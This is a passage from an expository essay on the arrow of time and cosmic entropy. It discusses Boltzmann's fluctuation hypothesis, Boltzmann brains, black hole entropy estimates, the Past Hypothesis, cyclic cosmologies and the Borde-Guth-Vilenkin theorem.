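The same paper contains a different explanation, which Boltzmann called assumption A, that the universe, or at least a very large part of it around us, started in a very improbable state and is still in one. He admitted that this was unprovable, but said that nobody can expect an explanation of the principle that explains everything else. A year earlier he had said that science could no more explain why the bodies around us are in an improbable state than why there are phenomena at all. He never firmly chose between the two pictures, and said that whether to indulge in such speculations was a matter of taste. But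 he thought that only the fluctuation picture could account for the second law without a one-way change of the entire universe from a definite beginning to an end.

### Far more order than we need

Boltzmann's own statistics create a problem for the fluctuation picture, because an unusual state nearly always has more ordinary states both before and after it. His 1895 letter illustrates this with dice. A stretch of 600 throws usually contains about 100 ones. If you find a stretch with 200 and move it 60 throws later, you lose 60 throws that probably contained 20 ones and gain 60 that probably contain 10, so the count drops to about 190. The same thing happens if you move it 60 throws earlier.

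Boltzmann made the same point about gases in his 1897 paper. A large departure from equilibrium is more often the peak of a fluctuation than a point on the slope of a larger one, because larger fluctuations are much rarer. But his account of our world requires us to be on the slope, well after a time when entropy was far lower. If the present state of the world is a fluctuation, entropy is almost certainly at its lowest now and was higher yesterday. Fossils, history books and our memories would then have formed by chance and would not record anything that happened.

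Sean Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, traces the objection to Boltzmann's proposal back to the British astronomer Arthur Eddington, who raised it in 1931. Eddington argued that if the universe only has to contain mathematical physicists, then at any given date it should be as disorganised as their existence allows. Our universe is far more orderly than that. People need a star and a planet, but not billions of other galaxies, and a fluctuation that produced only the solar system would be enormously more likely than one that produced everything we see. *An account of the arrow of time when scale is surplus* (2025) also makes this objection, and expresses doubt that we could ever test the hypothesis if it is part of a theory of many universes.

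Richard Feynman argued in his physics lectures at Caltech that the fluctuation idea makes a false prediction. If the order around us is a fluctuation, then when we look at a part of the world for the first time, "we will find it mixed up". But with every new telescope, astronomers have found more stars and galaxies obeying the same laws. Feynman concluded that the world is not a fluctuation, and that its order is left over from a time when entropy was much lower.

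### Boltzmann brains

In 2004 the cosmologists Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo took Eddington's reasoning to its extreme. If a fluctuation only has to produce an observer, the most likely one is the smallest that produces a thinking being, perhaps a lone brain surrounded by equilibrium, with memories of a life it never had. Such observers became known as Boltzmann brains.

Brains on Earth evolved, in a living world that sunlight keeps far from equilibrium. But evolution needs an Earth and a Sun, and a fluctuation that produced those would need a vastly larger dip in entropy than one that produced a single brain. Carroll explains that the brain's memories of a long past would not be evidence that the past happened, just as a photograph of a birthday party that formed by chance would give no reason to think there was ever a party.

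The same reasoning applies to fluctuations larger than a lone brain, so we cannot answer it by pointing out that we have bodies and can see a world around us. Among all the observers in such a universe who seem to be sitting in an office and remember checking the sky a moment ago, nearly all formed by chance along with the office and the memory. This weakens Feynman's test as well. New observations do count against the fluctuation proposal when we make them, but a moment later we have only a memory of them, which a fluctuation could also have produced.

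The usual argument against such a universe is that most of its observers would be Boltzmann brains, and we are not. Carroll rejects this argument because we have no evidence that distinguishes us from a chance fluctuation with exactly our experiences. He argues instead that nobody can have good reason to believe in a universe dominated by Boltzmann brains. We would believe in it because of what we know about physics, but if it were true, that knowledge would almost certainly have arisen by chance, and we would have no reason to trust it. Carroll calls a theory like this "cognitively unstable", a phrase he takes from the philosopher David Albert. He concedes that the theory might still be true, but recommends giving it a probability of zero, or very nearly zero, before looking at any evidence.

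James Hartle and Mark Srednicki objected to the usual argument's assumption that we should reason as if we were typical observers. Suppose there is an even chance that Jupiter is home to a trillion intelligent beings. If we assume we are typical of the solar system's inhabitants, our being human makes their existence less than 1 per cent likely, before anyone has looked for them. Hartle and Srednicki proposed that a cosmological theory should come with a separate rule for which of its observers we might be, and that this rule may exclude Boltzmann brains. Carroll accepts the point about Jupiter because we know we are not Jovians, but he objects that excluding the brains relies on a fact about ourselves that we cannot check. His objection seems right to me as a matter of evidence, though he too has to exclude the brains by an assumption made in advance.

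*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) disagrees with Carroll that Boltzmann brains count against a cosmology. It argues that the problem would arise even in a universe without them, because experience alone never justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Its remedy is a universal prior, a rule that, roughly, gives more weight to patterns that a short computer program could produce. Observers who use this prior will take themselves to be ordinary even if they know that their universe is full of Boltzmann brains, so the number of brains is no reason to reject a theory. Boltzmann's universe might then survive the objection, but our confidence in an orderly past would come from the prior rather than from his statistics.

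The question became pressing again after 1998, when astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. If the cause is a constant energy of empty space, matter will thin out but space will keep a tiny, fixed temperature forever, much like Boltzmann's universe in equilibrium. Carroll estimates that making a brain of at least 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons in such a space requires a drop in entropy of about 10⁶⁶k, so brains form at a rate of around e^(−10⁶⁶). Practically none would form within our universe's current age, but over e^(10¹²²) seconds there would be about e^(10¹²²) of them, compared with at most 10¹²⁴ ordinary observers.

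Empty space might decay into another state before many Boltzmann brains can form, which would avoid the problem. Carroll and two colleagues have also argued that empty space eventually settles into a quantum state that does not change with time, in which no real fluctuations occur, though physicists disagree about how to interpret such a state. Newer models of an eternal universe still have to avoid the same problem. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) requires each cycle to be short enough for ordinary observers to outnumber Boltzmann brains, which rules out a period as long as e^(10¹²²).

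Another reply is that the calculation takes only the present state as given when it asks how that state most probably arose. If we start instead from a state of very low entropy billions of years ago, the same statistics lead to rising entropy and mostly reliable records. David Wolpert, Carlo Rovelli and Jordan Scharnhorst stressed in 2025 that the statistics do not settle which moment to start from, so either choice is a further assumption. But we have a reason to prefer the low-entropy past. We learned the statistics from experiments, and we can trust those experiments only if our records of them are reliable. Assuming a low-entropy past returns us to Boltzmann's assumption A, which in its modern form is the Past Hypothesis.

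## What the Big Bang resolves and what it leaves unexplained

Boltzmann's assumption A was that the universe started in an improbable state, but he had no evidence that it had a start. Astronomers found evidence of one in the twentieth century. In 1929 Edwin Hubble reported that galaxies recede faster the farther away they are. Tracing the expansion backwards leads to a hot, dense state about 13.8 billion years ago, the Big Bang.

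The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, far too young to have reached equilibrium. About three-quarters of ordinary matter by mass is still hydrogen, the main fuel of stars, and the smallest stars can burn for trillions of years. *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe* (Egan and Lineweaver, 2009) estimates that the largest black holes will take about 10¹¹⁰ seconds, or 3 × 10¹⁰² years, to evaporate. Expansion also explains why the sky is cold. When the universe was about 380,000 years old, it was filled with radiation at roughly 3,000 K. Space has since stretched about 1,100-fold and cooled that radiation to 2.7 K, so stars can lose heat to their surroundings.

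The Belgian priest and physicist Georges Lemaître proposed such a beginning in a letter to *Nature* in May 1931, arguing from the second law. In quantum terms, he wrote, the total energy stays constant while the number of quanta carrying it keeps growing. Going back in time, we find fewer and fewer quanta, until perhaps a single one holds all the energy of the universe. He was answering Eddington, who had called the idea of a beginning repugnant in the same article in which he attacked Boltzmann's fluctuation.

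### An eternal universe that never runs down

The steady-state theory avoids the paradox without giving the universe a finite age. Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold, and separately Fred Hoyle, proposed it in 1948. In this theory, the universe has always expanded and has always looked much the same. New matter appears everywhere at the rate needed to keep the average density constant. If space holds one hydrogen atom per cubic metre, today's rate of expansion requires one new atom in each cubic metre about every 4.7 billion years, far too few for any laboratory to detect.

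Let s be the entropy per cubic metre, σ the entropy that stars and new matter add to each cubic metre per second, and H the rate at which distances grow, as a fraction of their length. Then

ds/dt = σ − 3Hs.

The last term is the dilution by expansion, with a factor of three because space has three dimensions. The entropy density settles at σ/3H and stays there. The matter also stays young on average, because old matter spreads out as space expands and new matter fills the gaps. At today's expansion rate, the average atom would be 4.7 billion years old, and fewer than one in 20,000 would be older than 47 billion years.

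The steady-state theory supplies the fresh fuel that Charlier's and Thomson's infinite universes lacked, but it requires matter to appear from nowhere. Bondi and Gold used the paradox to argue that our universe must be expanding, because an unchanging universe that did not expand would have reached equilibrium.

Observations contradicted the steady-state theory, which holds that the universe always looks the same. From the mid-1950s Martin Ryle's group at Cambridge counted radio sources and found more faint ones than the theory allowed. Most of the faint sources are very distant, and their radio waves left them long ago, so the universe must have been different then. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported a faint microwave glow from every direction. The Big Bang theory explains this glow as the cooled radiation of the hot early universe, a stage that the steady-state theory does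 not include.

### Why a finite age is not enough

Gas that has been in a flask for only a minute can already be in equilibrium if it started at a uniform temperature and pressure. A young universe could also have started in equilibrium, and then no stars would ever have formed.

The early universe looks like that flask. The microwave background has the spectrum of radiation in thermal equilibrium, and its temperature varies across the sky by only about one part in 100,000. If the early gas was in equilibrium, its entropy was already as high as it could be, and it is hard to see how entropy has kept rising since. The philosopher David Wallace calls this the Initial State Problem in *Gravity, entropy, and cosmology* (2009).

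The usual answer is gravity. Gas in a small box spreads out evenly, but a large enough cloud contracts under its own gravity, so a smooth universe is far from its final state. Wallace explains that in a cloud held together by its own gravity, the kinetic energy K and the gravitational energy U settle at U = −2K, so the total energy is E = −K. If the cloud radiates one unit of energy, its gravitational energy falls by two units, and the second unit goes into speeding up its molecules. A contracting star therefore gets hotter as it loses heat.

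Gravity can reverse the levelling of temperatures on which Clausius relied. If heat leaks from the core of a star cluster to its outskirts, the core contracts and heats up while the outskirts expand and cool, so the temperature difference grows. Wallace concludes that a system dominated by gravity has no equilibrium unless it becomes a black hole.

Matter itself loses entropy when it clumps, though it is often thought to gain it. By Wallace's rough estimate, ordinary matter in stars has about 25k less entropy per proton or neutron (where k is Boltzmann's constant) than it had as hot gas some 300,000 years after the Big Bang. The heat that escapes during the collapse carries more entropy than the matter loses.

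### How much entropy there is

Black holes are different, because they hold the entropy themselves. A black hole of mass M that does not rotate has entropy

S = 4πkGM²/(ħc),

where G is the gravitational constant, ħ the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. For the mass of the Sun this comes to about 10⁷⁷k, whereas the Sun itself has about 10⁵⁸k. Entropy grows with the square of the mass, so two equal black holes that merge without losing energy double their total. The black hole at the centre of our galaxy, with about 4.3 million solar masses, has an entropy of about 2 × 10⁹⁰k, more than all the background light and neutrinos in the observable universe.

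Steven Frautschi pointed out in 1982 that black holes dominate the entropy of the universe. Roger Penrose later estimated their total entropy at about 10¹⁰¹k, assuming, according to *Biocosmology* (2022), that our galaxy's central black hole was typical. Egan and Lineweaver used a measured distribution of masses that included much heavier black holes, and got about a thousand times more. *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* (Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues, 2024) gives a lower total, though the figure in its calculation is about a twentieth of the one in its summary table.

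| Entropy in units of k | Penrose | Egan and Lineweaver | Profumo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background light | 10⁸⁸ | 5.4 × 10⁸⁹ | 5.2 × 10⁸⁹ |
| Supermassive black holes | 10¹⁰¹ | 3.1 × 10¹⁰⁴ | 8.6 × 10¹⁰¹ or 1.8 × 10¹⁰³ |
| Possible maximum | 10¹²³ | about 10¹²³ | 3.0 × 10¹²² |

Penrose obtained his maximum by imagining all the matter in the observable universe in one black hole. The maximum in the last column is the entropy of the cosmic event horizon, the boundary beyond which light leaving now will never reach us. Even by the largest estimate of black hole entropy, the universe has only about one part in 10¹⁸ of its maximum possible entropy. Before black holes formed, its entropy was lower by a factor of at least a trillion.

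Penrose expressed the gap between today's entropy and the maximum as a probability. *Foundations of Quantum Gravity* (2013) explains that he took today's entropy as an upper limit on the initial entropy. The fraction of all possible states as orderly as the initial one is then at most e^((S_now − S_max)/k), or about one in 10^(10¹²³). The disagreement over black holes makes no practical difference to this number, because 10¹⁰⁴ is negligible beside 10¹²³.

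### Where sunlight gets its low entropy

Penrose also held that the smoothness of the early gas is the source of the low entropy that life on Earth depends on. The philosopher Huw Price went further and called it the only anomaly needed to explain all the low-entropy systems we find. Wallace argues that both overrate gravity. A typical star contracts for about ten million years, then shines by nuclear fusion for about ten billion years, with comparable power in both phases. Most of its energy output therefore comes from fusing hydrogen into helium, which is possible because hydrogen is not the equilibrium state of matter at the temperature of a star's core.

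So much hydrogen survived because the universe expanded too quickly for fusion to reach equilibrium. Above about 10¹¹ K, free protons and neutrons were the equilibrium state. As the gas cooled, the equilibrium state shifted to heavier nuclei, ultimately iron, but only about a quarter of the protons and neutrons ended up in helium before the gas became too cool and thin to fuse. The rest stayed as hydrogen, which was out of equilibrium but not reacting, like an unlit mixture of hydrogen and oxygen. It fuses in stars, where gravity compresses and heats it.

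Wallace compares the early universe to gas behind a piston. If the piston moves out slowly enough, the gas stays in equilibrium and its entropy does not change, but if the piston moves faster than the gas can adjust, the gas falls out of equilibrium. The early gas was in equilibrium for the universe's size at the time, but the universe was expanding. Rovelli (2019), in *Where Was Past Low-Entropy?*, likewise locates most of the low entropy in a single quantity, the scale factor, which measures how far space has expanded.

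This account explains the Sun's fuel better than the usual one, but it still needs a smooth beginning, because if most matter had started out in black holes, little hydrogen would have been left to burn. Wallace accepts that the entropy of gravity matters to how improbable the beginning was, but takes no side on whether that improbability needs explaining.

### The Past Hypothesis

David Albert coined the term "Past Hypothesis" for the assumption that the universe began with very low entropy. Penrose wanted a law of nature that would explain this beginning. He proposed that Weyl curvature, the part of spacetime curvature that grows as matter clumps, must be zero at the beginning of the universe but need not be zero at the end.

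The philosopher John Earman called the Past Hypothesis, the claim that the universe began in a state of very low entropy, "not even false" (quoted in Gryb 2020, *New Difficulties for the Past Hypothesis*). Boltzmann's entropy depends on counting states, and there is no agreed way to count the states of a gravitational field. The problem is partly mathematical, because the possible states of a field form a space with infinitely many dimensions, where the usual way of assigning volumes breaks down.

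Gryb adds a difficulty that would remain even if physicists solved that one. The only natural way of counting universes that gives the same answer at all times treats two universes as different even if they differ only in overall scale, although nobody inside them could tell them apart. Dropping this method removes the duplicates, but it also removes the reason for calling the initial state improbable.

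Wallace replies to Earman that we can count the states of the matter in a large region in the ordinary way, treating gravity as a force between the particles. This lets us compare the entropy of the hot gas with that of the stars and starlight that came from it. It does not justify Penrose's odds, which depend on comparing the early universe with every other state it might have had. The claim that entropy used to be lower is therefore much more secure than any estimate of how unlikely that low entropy was.

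Price thinks the initial state needs explaining. In *The Thermodynamic Arrow* he complains that rival accounts of the second law do not answer the same question. He thinks the puzzle is why entropy was ever low. He also warns against a temporal double standard. If the universe collapsed, we would be astonished to see its matter become smooth just before the end. He argues that a smooth beginning should astonish us just as much, because the basic laws work almost equally well in both directions of time.

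In *There is no Puzzle about the Low-Entropy Past*, Callender admits that a low-entropy start is strange. Viewed in reverse, he writes, it is far more surprising than a universe that ends with all 49 imperial Fabergé eggs in one sock drawer. But he denies that it needs further explanation. An earlier state of even lower entropy would lead naturally to the one we want to explain, though it would be even more improbable. And because we have seen only one universe, we have no experience of how universes usually begin. He proposes that we accept the low-entropy start as a basic fact, or perhaps as a law.

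Callender is right that Penrose's number alone does not show that anything needs explaining, because nobody drew the initial state at random from a collection of possible states. But the smoothness of the early universe is a simple pattern shared by an enormous number of particles, and physicists have often explained patterns of that kind, so his argument gives no reason to stop looking for an explanation.

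Many cosmologists' candidate explanation for the early universe's smooth, low-entropy state is inflation, a brief burst of extremely rapid expansion. It would have stretched a tiny patch into a vast, smooth region, which accounts for the smoothness but not the low entropy. Profumo and colleagues estimate that the entropy density rose by a factor of 10⁶⁵ or more when inflation ended and its energy turned into hot matter. The patch must therefore have started with far less entropy than the hot gas that inflation is supposed to explain.

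### Cycles before the Big Bang

The evidence for the Big Bang shows that the universe was once hot and dense, but not that time began then. If the universe existed earlier, the heat death paradox returns, because the universe may already have had enough time to reach equilibrium.

In 1931 the American physicist Richard Tolman studied a universe that repeatedly expands and collapses. Stars and other irreversible processes raise its entropy in both phases, so it is hotter at a given size when contracting than it was when expanding. The next cycle then starts with more energy in matter and radiation, grows larger and lasts longer. Earlier cycles were therefore shorter. If each cycle lasts 10 per cent longer than the one before, even infinitely many earlier cycles add up to only ten times the length of the present one.

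Some newer models stop the growth without dealing with entropy. *A Non-Singular Cyclic Universe from Modified Gravity* (2026) changes the law of gravity so that every cycle has the same minimum and maximum size. Entropy can still make the cycles longer, which the paper leaves to later work. *Dynamical systems analysis of an Einstein-Cartan ekpyrotic nonsingular bounce cosmology* (2025) also avoids infinite density at the bounce, but it calls entropy "the main conceptual obstacle" for any cyclic universe.

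Other models dilute the entropy, as the steady-state theory does. In a proposal by Anna Ijjas and Paul Steinhardt, the rate of expansion repeats from cycle to cycle, but space grows much more in each expansion than it shrinks in the contraction that follows. *Cycles Without End* (2026) also relies on dilution, and puts the eventual entropy of our universe's black holes at 10¹⁰⁰k to 10¹⁰⁴k. Diluting the larger amount to about 1k in a volume the size of today's observable universe requires all distances to grow by a factor of about 5 × 10³⁴. If dark energy, the cause of the present acceleration, stays constant, that will take about 1.4 trillion years.

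None of this destroys entropy. *The alternative scalar field dark sector of the Universe* (2026) explains that the expansion carries black holes out of the small region that becomes the next cycle's observable universe. Observers in each cycle therefore find about as much entropy around them as in the last, but the universe as a whole does not repeat, because its total entropy can keep rising forever.

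### The theorem of Borde, Guth and Vilenkin

Diluting entropy requires more expansion than contraction, which creates a different problem for an eternal past. Borde, Guth and Vilenkin (2003), in *Inflationary spacetimes are not past-complete*, considered a particle coasting freely through an expanding universe. Expansion slows the particle relative to the matter around it, so in the past it was moving faster. Going further back, its speed approaches that of light and its clock runs ever slower compared with those of the surrounding matter. If the expansion rate along its path has averaged H_av, the time τ on its clock satisfies

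τ ≤ (1/H_av) × ½ ln[(γ + 1)/(γ − 1)],

where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) and v is its present speed relative to the matter around it. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, γ is 1.25 and the logarithmic factor is about 1.1. If H_av equals today's rate of expansion, the particle's past is at most about 15 billion years long.

The proof requires only that the average rate of expansion stays above some fixed positive value, however far back we take the average. It does not assume that the universe is uniform or that it contains a particular kind of matter. The theorem shows that a region which has been expanding on average cannot extend forever into the past. Something else must lie at its edge, perhaps a quantum origin or an earlier contraction, so the theorem does not prove that the universe had a beginning.

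The condition covers many cyclic models. Kinney (2026), in *Geodesic Completeness in General Cosmological Scenarios*, shows that the Ijjas–Steinhardt universe has an incomplete past because of how it reduces its entropy density. Space grows overall in every cycle, which dilutes the entropy but also makes the average expansion positive. A past-eternal version would need an earlier, non-cyclic phase.

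The theorem still allows other eternal universes. One example has the scale factor a(t) = a₀(1 + e^(Ht)). This universe always expands, but its size was almost constant in the distant past. Its total growth up to now is finite, so its average expansion rate over the infinite past is zero. Kinney notes that, if space is flat, this "loitering" requires a form of energy unlike any known matter. *Inflationary resolution of the initial singularity* (2024) constructs inflating universes with complete pasts. *Geodesic completeness, cosmological bounces and inflation* (2024) finds that a complete past requires a bounce, a loitering phase or an origin in an almost static state.

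A complete past in this sense implies nothing about entropy. A universe that stayed nearly static forever before it began to expand is much like Joly's "unprogressive eternity". Both require an explanation of why the universe stayed orderly for so long and then changed.

### Entropy without a maximum

Carroll and Chen, in *Spontaneous Inflation and the Origin of the Arrow of Time* (2004), tried to explain the arrow of time without assuming a special beginning. They assumed that entropy has no maximum, so it can rise from any state. They compared the universe to a ball that rolls up an endless slope, stops and rolls back down. The ball's distance from its turning point grows without limit in both directions of time, and entropy would likewise grow without limit in both directions from a minimum at some moment. Observers on each side would call the direction of the minimum the past, as in Boltzmann's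 proposal, but the minimum would not have to be a rare fluctuation.

Their model also has to produce regions like ours. They argued that almost any universe thins out into nearly empty space, where a tiny patch will very occasionally start to inflate and grow into a new universe with a low-entropy beginning. Each such event adds to the total entropy, so the process can continue indefinitely. The theorem of Borde and colleagues need not apply, since the far side of the entropy minimum is contracting when described in our direction of time.

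The physics of that rare event is uncertain. Carroll and Chen concede that nobody has a reliable account of entropy in quantum gravity, and without one we cannot check whether entropy has no maximum or how often such patches would form. *Comment on "Spontaneous Inflation and the Origin of the Arrow of Time"* accepts that entropy has no maximum but disputes the symmetry, arguing that from a typical state, entropy at each place rises in only one direction of time, which is determined by chance.
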